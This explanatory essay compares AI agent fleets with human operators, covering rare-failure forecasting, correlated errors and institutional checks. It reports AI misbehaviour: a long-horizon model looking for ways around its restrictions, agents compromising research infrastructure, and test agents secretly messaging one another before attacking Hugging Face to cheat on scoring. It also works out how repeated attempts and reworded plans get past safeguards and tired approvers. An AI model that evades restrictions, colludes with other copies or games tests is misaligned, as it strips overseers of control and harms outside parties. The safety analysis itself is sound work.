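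Some newer agents act without waiting for a request. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which are always on, watch a user's email and calendar for changes, and browse websites on their own cloud computers. The user still has to confirm every payment. The number of questions people ask limits how many bad answers a chatbot can give, but an agent like this can keep making decisions while its user is asleep.

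### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to handle billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger release.

An ordinary test records whether the model gave a harmful answer to each query. But a language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues measure the chance that a query produces the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They can estimate this by asking the same query many times or, for one specific answer, compute it directly from the model. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 and answers harmfully once looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is one in 10,000.

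Next, they look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. The worst of 1,000 queries is usually worse than the worst of 100, because a larger sample includes stranger cases. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For each of these, they find the share of queries that score at least as high, then fit one straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of the shares. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives a forecast for the worst of a million queries.

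The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

Here *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, and the fitted line determines the constants *C* and *k*. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores might fit the first two rows of this table, and the line would then give the rest:

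| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

An ordinary test of these 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing wrong. The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole release. This is one minus the product of each query's own chance of getting a harmless answer. Jones and colleagues found that the chance for a whole release can be high even if no single query is likely to get a harmful answer.

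Researchers tested the forecasts by trying to get Anthropic's models to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

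The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were better in the more realistic version of the test, where the researchers sampled full answers from a model and checked them for useful instructions. In that version, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

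Another experiment is closer to how agents behave. The researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere. Where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and the researchers point out that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

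The forecasts also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, but malicious users have good reason to send different ones. The largest release in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while forecasting a day of the fleet's decisions from 1,000 test cases means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues think the method would still work at much larger scales, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

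Li and colleagues' 2026 upper limit avoids some of this guesswork because it doesn't assume that a straight-line trend will continue. But it covers only the next case. If testing shows that the next case has at most a one in 10,000 chance of producing a new kind of failure, the fleet could still encounter up to 10,000 new kinds in a day.

Developers can put a model in the same situation 500 times and count the failures. They can't test a human mentor this way, because the mentor would remember earlier attempts. An agent's rate of rare errors may therefore be easier to estimate than its mentor's, at least in situations that developers can simulate.

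### When an agent keeps trying

An agent can also make many attempts at a single task. Suppose a safety restriction blocks an agent from reaching its goal, and each attempt to get past it has a one in 1,000 chance of success. A person who tries three times and gives up has a 0.3% chance of getting past. An agent that tries once a minute makes 1,000 attempts in under 17 hours, which gives it a 63% chance. The agent is about 200 times as likely as the person to get past the restriction, even though their chances on any one attempt are the same.

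This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. The same average of one in 1,000 could mean that 1% of restrictions have a weakness and that each attempt finds it 10% of the time. However often the agent tries to get past a restriction, its chance of success then never exceeds 1%, because the other 99% of restrictions are sound. An agent that learns from each failure, however, could do better than the calculation predicts. For the same average, persistence is therefore more dangerous when every restriction is slightly weak than when nearly all of them are sound.

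People who approve an agent's plans can also have a small chance of error on every plan. If a tired supervisor wrongly approves a dangerous plan once in 200 times, an agent that rewords the plan and submits it 50 times has a 22% chance of getting it approved.

Agents are working for longer without stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reported that the longest runs of Claude Code, its coding agent, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June.

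OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model trained for very long tasks. The model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user, and it sometimes looked for ways around its limits. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction where earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that a series of steps could each look acceptable and still lead to a result nobody would have approved. Its tests before release had missed these failures.

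OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

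This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Several weeks without a serious incident is weak evidence about rare failures. On the day OpenAI published the account, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That may have had nothing to do with the model in the account, but OpenAI clearly hadn't solved the general problem.

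Persistence has benefits too. An agent that doesn't get tired won't make the extra mistakes that tired people make, and it often finds a safe solution on its second or third attempt. Designers could keep much of this benefit by limiting how many times an agent may try to get past a refusal, while allowing unlimited attempts at ordinary parts of the task.

### What if the AI only replaces people?

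Comparing one mentor with a fleet is unfair in one way, because the fleet does the work of half a million people who each take 200 decisions a day. If those people were all as good as the mentor, they would also make ten severe errors a day. Replacing them with agents that err at the same rate would leave that number unchanged, and agents that err half as often would prevent five severe errors a day. By this argument, only the error rate per task matters if AI takes over human work one task at a time.

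This is right as long as the agents do the same tasks, the same number of times, with the same harm from each error. A regulator who rejected the fleet because of its ten daily errors would be choosing ten daily errors by people. (The timing could still differ, since copies of one agent may all fail on the same day.)

But cheap work tends to grow. If the error rate stays at the human level, the number of severe errors grows with the number of tasks, and only a lower rate can hold it steady:

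| Tasks after agents take over | Severe errors a day at the human rate | Rate needed to keep to ten a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 100 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 37% more | 13.7 | 1 in 13.7 million |
| Eight times as many | 80 | 1 in 80 million |

The middle row comes from *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), an outside summary of a study of Anthropic's own staff. It reports that 27% of the work they completed "would not have been done at all" without Claude. If they would have done the other 73% anyway, their total work grew by about 37%. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, also describes this kind of growth. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. They were adding to the researchers' work, and people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that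 would take a person four to eight hours.

The last row uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If every line carried the same risk as before, eight times the code would bring eight times the severe errors. If output only slightly more than doubled, that would be nearly four times as many severe errors per unit of useful work, but the true ratio could be much lower because Kwa's estimate is a minimum.

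Benefits grow with volume as well, and for harms that people can recover from, this can justify a lot of errors. Suppose each decision brings a benefit of £6 and a severe error costs £50 million. At one error in 10 million decisions, the expected loss is £5 per decision, which leaves a net gain of £1. A fleet making 100 million decisions a day would then average ten severe errors a day and still come out £100 million ahead. Ten times the volume would bring ten times the errors and ten times the gain, so volume alone doesn't turn a good trade into a bad one. People could still reasonably object, especially if the gains go to the company and the accidents happen to its neighbours.

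That changes if a single error can do harm that everyone shares and nobody can undo, because the benefits stop too. If each decision is worth *v* and has a chance *p* of ending everything, the expected benefit from *n* decisions is

$$v \times \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

which can never exceed *v*/*p*. With the same figures, that is £60 million in total, however long the fleet runs. At 100 million decisions a day, it would last 2.4 hours on average. Doubling the volume would bring the benefits sooner and the disaster sooner, without raising the limit, while cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise the limit tenfold.

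Half a million people with the same rate of fatal errors would also last only 2.4 hours on average before one occurred. Billions of people make decisions every day, and have done so for a very long time, so their rate of fatal errors must be far below one in 10 million. The mentor's rate of ordinary severe errors, such as blacking out a region, gives almost no information about that rate.

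## What changes when thousands of copies share one teacher's mistakes?

The fleet's ten severe errors a day came from the number of decisions it made. Copying adds a separate problem by making errors happen together, though their average number stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 regional grids each use an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a blackout on a cold evening. If the agents err independently, ten regions lose power on average, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in 500. If the agents are copies that all respond to the same weather in the same way, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no region loses power and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

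Ten regions without power can borrow electricity and repair crews from their neighbours in a way that 1,000 regions can't. If harm grew with the square of the number of regions that fail at once, average harm would be about 90 times as high with identical agents as with independent ones.

### How many independent agents is a fleet worth?

Most fleets would fall between these extremes. The correlation ρ measures how strongly errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, uses a simple model in which all the copies share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise each errs independently. If ρ is 0.1 and each copy errs 1% of the time, all 1,000 grids fail together on one cold evening in 1,000.

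Correlation also limits what a company gains by asking many copies for their opinion. The average of *n* independent judgements has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one judgement. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large. So *n* correlated judges are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 10.

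| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI agents that share a base model. Adding agents or varying their prompts can't remove an error that all of them make.

But the effective number doesn't measure how bad the worst evening could be. Suppose 9% of evenings are difficult, each copy independently has an 11% chance of failing on those, and no copy ever fails on the others. The average error rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but a difficult evening now means about 110 blackouts and almost never 1,000. A majority vote among the copies would prevent nearly all of these blackouts, but none of those that happen when every copy makes the same mistake.

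The error's trigger also matters. A flaw that appears only after an odd combination of local faults will cause trouble in one region at a time, even if every region's agent has it. A flaw triggered by a storm, a clock change or a software update can appear everywhere on the same day, as happened with Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut.

### How one teacher's quirks reach many systems

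Imitation is the most direct way for copies to pick up a teacher's mistakes. The senior operator skips one inspection in 500, and operators at other grids have different bad habits. If a company replaces them all with agents trained on him, 1,000 control rooms will have the same bad habit.

Training data can spread habits more widely, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several language models with people. Their first study, as described in the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, an account of the same research, used a representative US sample of 285 people and 22 realistic dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than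 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting.

A second, preregistered study with 490 people found the same bias and a new one. Unlike the participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so a question's phrasing could change a model's decision even when the physical action was the same. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

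An agent with the second bias, towards answering "no", might say "no" when a grid operator asks whether to disconnect an overloaded line, and "no" again when asked whether to leave it connected. If 1,000 control rooms use the same standard wording, they will all get the same wrong answer. However, answers to such questions are an unreliable guide to a model's moral views. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements couldn't be upheld. Cheung and colleagues' finding is less exposed to this problem because they tested different wordings, and the bias towards "no" is itself a sensitivity to wording.

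Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the student 50 questions like "What is your favourite animal?", 100 times each.

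Wolves appeared in 8.9% of one student model's answers before training, and in up to 50% after it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. That was with the standard instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. When the researchers instead used instructions that named ChatGPT, in both training and testing, the figure reached 98%.

But the effect was fragile. A student trained with the ChatGPT instructions and tested with no instructions mentioned wolves only about 13% of the time. The researchers had used LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights alone and learning a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. The Llama 3.1 models didn't show it at all. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o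 and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can cross between models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that handle images as well as text, and it grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

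A fondness for wolves is very different from a habit of skipping inspections, and we shouldn't assume that most bad habits spread this way. But if a company trains a new grid agent on an old one's logs, deleting every record that shows a bad habit may not keep the new agent from learning it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying agents from several developers seems an obvious remedy for shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this provides, using over 350 models. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

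| Test | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

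Several models can amount to only a few independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

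People don't judge independently either. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as four to six independent ones on these tasks. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer sometimes meant only that the model disagreed with most people. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

A larger panel hardly helped. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models gave about two effective votes on the same kind of task. Replacing at most two of a small panel's strongest members with weaker but less similar models raised another measure of its effective size by 25–56% and made it slightly more accurate. So a company can make a panel more varied, but it has to measure that variety. Counting suppliers is a poor substitute, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity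 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also points out.

Agents also share mistakes in practical work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 48 versions of a program written by AI agents, each tested on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The failures weren't independent, and groups of versions failed on the same inputs even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Knight and Leveson found in the 1980s that programs written separately by people also fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) summarises a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict, and 57.2% of errors happened while the agents agreed.

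However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which studied code from data-science competitions, found that AI assistants seem to make people's code look more alike while leaving their approaches to the problem diverse. So agents that write in the same style may still fail in different ways, which is another reason to measure errors directly.

### A better tool that makes everyone worse off

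Writers on farming and computer security had long warned that a single pathogen or bug can ruin a uniform system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that uniformity can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. The paper considers two firms that each choose between their own recruiter and a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter.

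Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from the same three candidates, only one of whom is any good. A firm's own recruiter ranks him first 50% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms ranks him first 60% of the time. When he isn't ranked first, he is equally likely to be second or third. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever he is in its top two, which is 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, one of them hires him about 81% of the time, because the second recruiter sometimes spots him when the first has missed him. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and the good candidate is hired slightly less often.

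Kleinberg and Raghavan's Theorem 1 gives general conditions under which this happens. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random.

Raghavan has since argued, with Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose, and that the objections that have some force aren't decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. These are good reasons not to worry much about a small loss in the average quality of hiring, but they are less reassuring about power grids,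 where the main worry is that everything fails at the same time.

### When the copies can talk to each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

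Part of the explanation is that the agents shared a disposition, and copies with the same disposition can misbehave in the same way without communicating. Many agents started looking for ways to cheat before they had found each other, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, so most of the agents involved were probably copies of it. The news site CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier.

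Communication made the attack much worse. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

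If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part in the attack, so joining the board seems to have made a very large difference. But most agents on the board were already trying to cheat, and they might have been unusually willing to join an attack. To separate the board's effect from that willingness, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with no way to communicate. METR's three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, some of which were incomplete.

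Communication between copies can raise the average number of failures, which copying alone doesn't do. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a restriction, one succeeds on average. If they share what they find and all of them use it, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way past and all 1,000 then succeed, so the average rises to 632.

### One correction for every copy

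Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to fix. A company that finds a bad habit in one copy can remove it from all of them at once, whereas 1,000 human operators would each have to unlearn their own habits. It can also test one copy thoroughly and apply the results to the rest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes plans to change how the company trains and audits its models, and any improvement should reach every copy of the models it trains that way.

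Being able to correct every copy at once can outweigh the loss of variety by a wide margin. Suppose each human operator has a different dangerous habit that causes an accident about once in ten years, and he drops the habit after his first accident. Over ten years, 1,000 operators will have about 630 accidents. The true figure would be lower, because operators also learn from each other's accidents. If 1,000 copies instead share one habit with the same odds, the first accident will happen after about four days. If the company takes two weeks to fix the habit, there will be about four more accidents, for a total of about five.

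But if a storm triggers the habit everywhere at once, the copies have 1,000 accidents before anyone can fix it. If harm is proportional to the number of accidents, the copies still do better on average as long as fewer than about 63% of dangerous habits can fail everywhere at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous accidents, that limit falls to about one habit in 1,600.

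Uniform agents therefore make sense where accidents happen one at a time, people notice them quickly and the first few do limited damage. These conditions probably hold for a grid agent's small routing mistakes, but probably not for its response to a continent-wide cold spell. They never hold for a disaster that nobody can undo, because the correction would come too late.

Testing one copy for all the others works only if the test conditions match those in use. The student that mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers would have looked nearly normal to a tester who left out the opening instructions. The tester also shouldn't be too similar to the agent, since Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes they do.

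A correction can also contain a mistake, and that mistake will reach every grid just as fast. The company could try each change in a few regions first and keep a second, separately trained agent in some other regions. A trial of a few weeks would catch most everyday faults, but it would probably miss one that only shows up in a once-a-decade storm.

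## How much of human safety comes from institutions and a slow pace?

The senior operator's rate of one severe error in 100,000 decisions counts only the mistakes that reached the grid. Suppose he picks a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions. A colleague who must countersign his switching plans catches nine out of ten of these, and the protective relays stop nine out of ten of the rest. That leaves 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, so his own error rate is a hundred times the recorded rate.

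An agent that copies him exactly copies the one in 1,000. How often it then causes a severe error depends on which checks the company keeps:

| Set-up | Severe errors per decision | Expected in the agent's 20,000 decisions a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague and relays both in place | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Both in place, but the colleague is overloaded and catches only half | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
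| Relays only | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

These catch rates are invented. Real ones are hard to get because people often don't record the mistakes they catch in time.

### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and its victims, each with weaknesses, like holes, that open and close at random. Harm happens when the holes line up. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, Reason traced the holes to active and latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations by people on the front line, such as an operator who opens the wrong breaker. Latent failures come from poor management decisions or flawed technology, such as a shift plan that leaves nobody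 free to countersign.

A latent failure can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a budget cut disables both checks on an operator's work one evening in twenty, and each check misses one mistake in ten, averaged over all evenings. If the checks failed independently, 1% of his mistakes would get past both. Because the cut disables both on the same evenings, about 5.3% do.

The model's popularity doesn't show that adding a slice makes anyone safer. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-event model and warns that the assumptions in any accident model shape what an analysis finds. An investigator who uses this model will probably look for a missing slice.

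The simplest extra safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a dangerous action alone. Banks use it for large payments and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. It protects against one person's mistake or malice, but it depends on the second person checking. If the operator's colleague misses 10% of dangerous plans when he reads them all, he will miss 55% when he signs half the plans unread, and the paperwork will look the same in both cases.

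### Two studies of the same checklist

Surgery offers a way to measure what a team's checks contribute. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, that introduced a 19-item checklist meant to improve communication and make care more consistent. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32), and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

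The surgeons can't have become nearly twice as skilled within a year. If the checklist caused the whole improvement, a better routine could have prevented almost half of the earlier deaths. But Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, so other changes in those months may explain part of the fall in deaths. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were tracking the results.

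David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with the three months after. Each period covered more than 100,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed. If the checklist had halved deaths, as it seemed to in the first study, there would have been at least 350 fewer deaths in the second period.

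The first study may have overstated the effect. Ontario may also have had less to gain, since its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the first study's hospitals after it, though the mix of operations also differed. Or some Ontario hospitals may have filled in the form without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. A hospital can adopt a checklist in an afternoon, but it may take years before a junior nurse feels able to interrupt a surgeon. The two studies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

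Given the disagreement, a company that wants to put checks around an agent has reason to measure how well each one works, because having an approval step on an organisation chart is little evidence that it catches faults. The company could mix some plans with known faults among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

### The minutes that mattered in 1983

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the system's command centre, judged it a false alarm. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, he became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war".

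Petrov reasoned that a real attack would have been a barrage, since five missiles couldn't cripple the Soviet Union. He also had doubts about the satellites. Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov was also only one layer of the Soviet system. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces interviewed in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), doubts that Petrov single-handedly prevented a strike. Any alert went automatically to the air defence forces, then the general staff, then the national leadership, and Podvig thinks none of them would have launched on that information. Nobody can test what frightened leaders would have done that night, and their decision would have been harder if the duty officer had told them the attack was real. But if Podvig is right,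 most of the safety that people credit to Petrov came from the system above him.

On either account, the radar was the check that could settle the question, and it needed minutes. Those minutes were available because nobody had to act on the satellites' report at once. Korducki describes the satellites as meant to give the Soviet leadership a few extra minutes to decide, and this also left time for radar data that contradicted the satellites' report. An automatic system with exactly Petrov's judgement, but with authority to respond within a second, would have had to decide without the radar.

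### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the system that sent out stock orders for Knight Capital, a US broker, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. Knight settled the resulting case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC regulates US securities markets.)

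The fault developed over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 staff moved the part that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

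When trading opened, orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A person making the same mistake by hand, repeating an order every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in that time. The SEC observed that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

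Knight had several chances to stop it. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but these emails weren't meant as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool couldn't halt trading. Technicians then tried to fix the system while it ran. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers malfunction too. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to its trading. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in under a second.

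| Check | Time it needed | Did it have that time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground radar, 1983 | Minutes | Yes, and it showed no missiles |
| Second technician at Knight | Probably minutes | Yes, up to five days, but Knight didn't require one |
| Reading the warning emails | Minutes | Yes, 89 minutes, but nobody acted on them |
| Staff diagnosing the fault during trading | About 45 minutes | No, the loss averaged 10 million dollars a minute |
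| Automatic trading limit | Under a second | Yes, but Knight hadn't connected it |

Once the orders were flowing, people were far too slow to diagnose the problem. Only the checks before the first trade and the one that ran as fast as the trading could have worked. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. A slow pace gives an institution the opportunity to catch a mistake, but someone must be responsible for catching it.

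Institutions also have to learn the right lesson from small failures. Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### When the checkers can't keep up

Software teams use a check similar to the countersignature. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double each engineer's output of merged changes within a year. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

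| Measure | Early level | Level by April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes proposed per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the volume and the share are compared from the same starting point, the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

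The share of reverts, changes that only undo earlier ones, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were as likely to have a human reviewer, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

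Much of the old reviewing may have achieved little, so losing some of it did little harm. That would fit the Ontario result. Or the harm may not have appeared yet. Knight's staff broke Power Peg in 2005, and for seven years no revert rate would have revealed it. Flat revert rates over ten months are good evidence about ordinary bugs, which people notice quickly, but much weaker evidence about the rare errors that a second reader is there to catch. Even ordinary bugs become more numerous if their share stays steady while the number of changes grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while all changes rose about 1.8 times.

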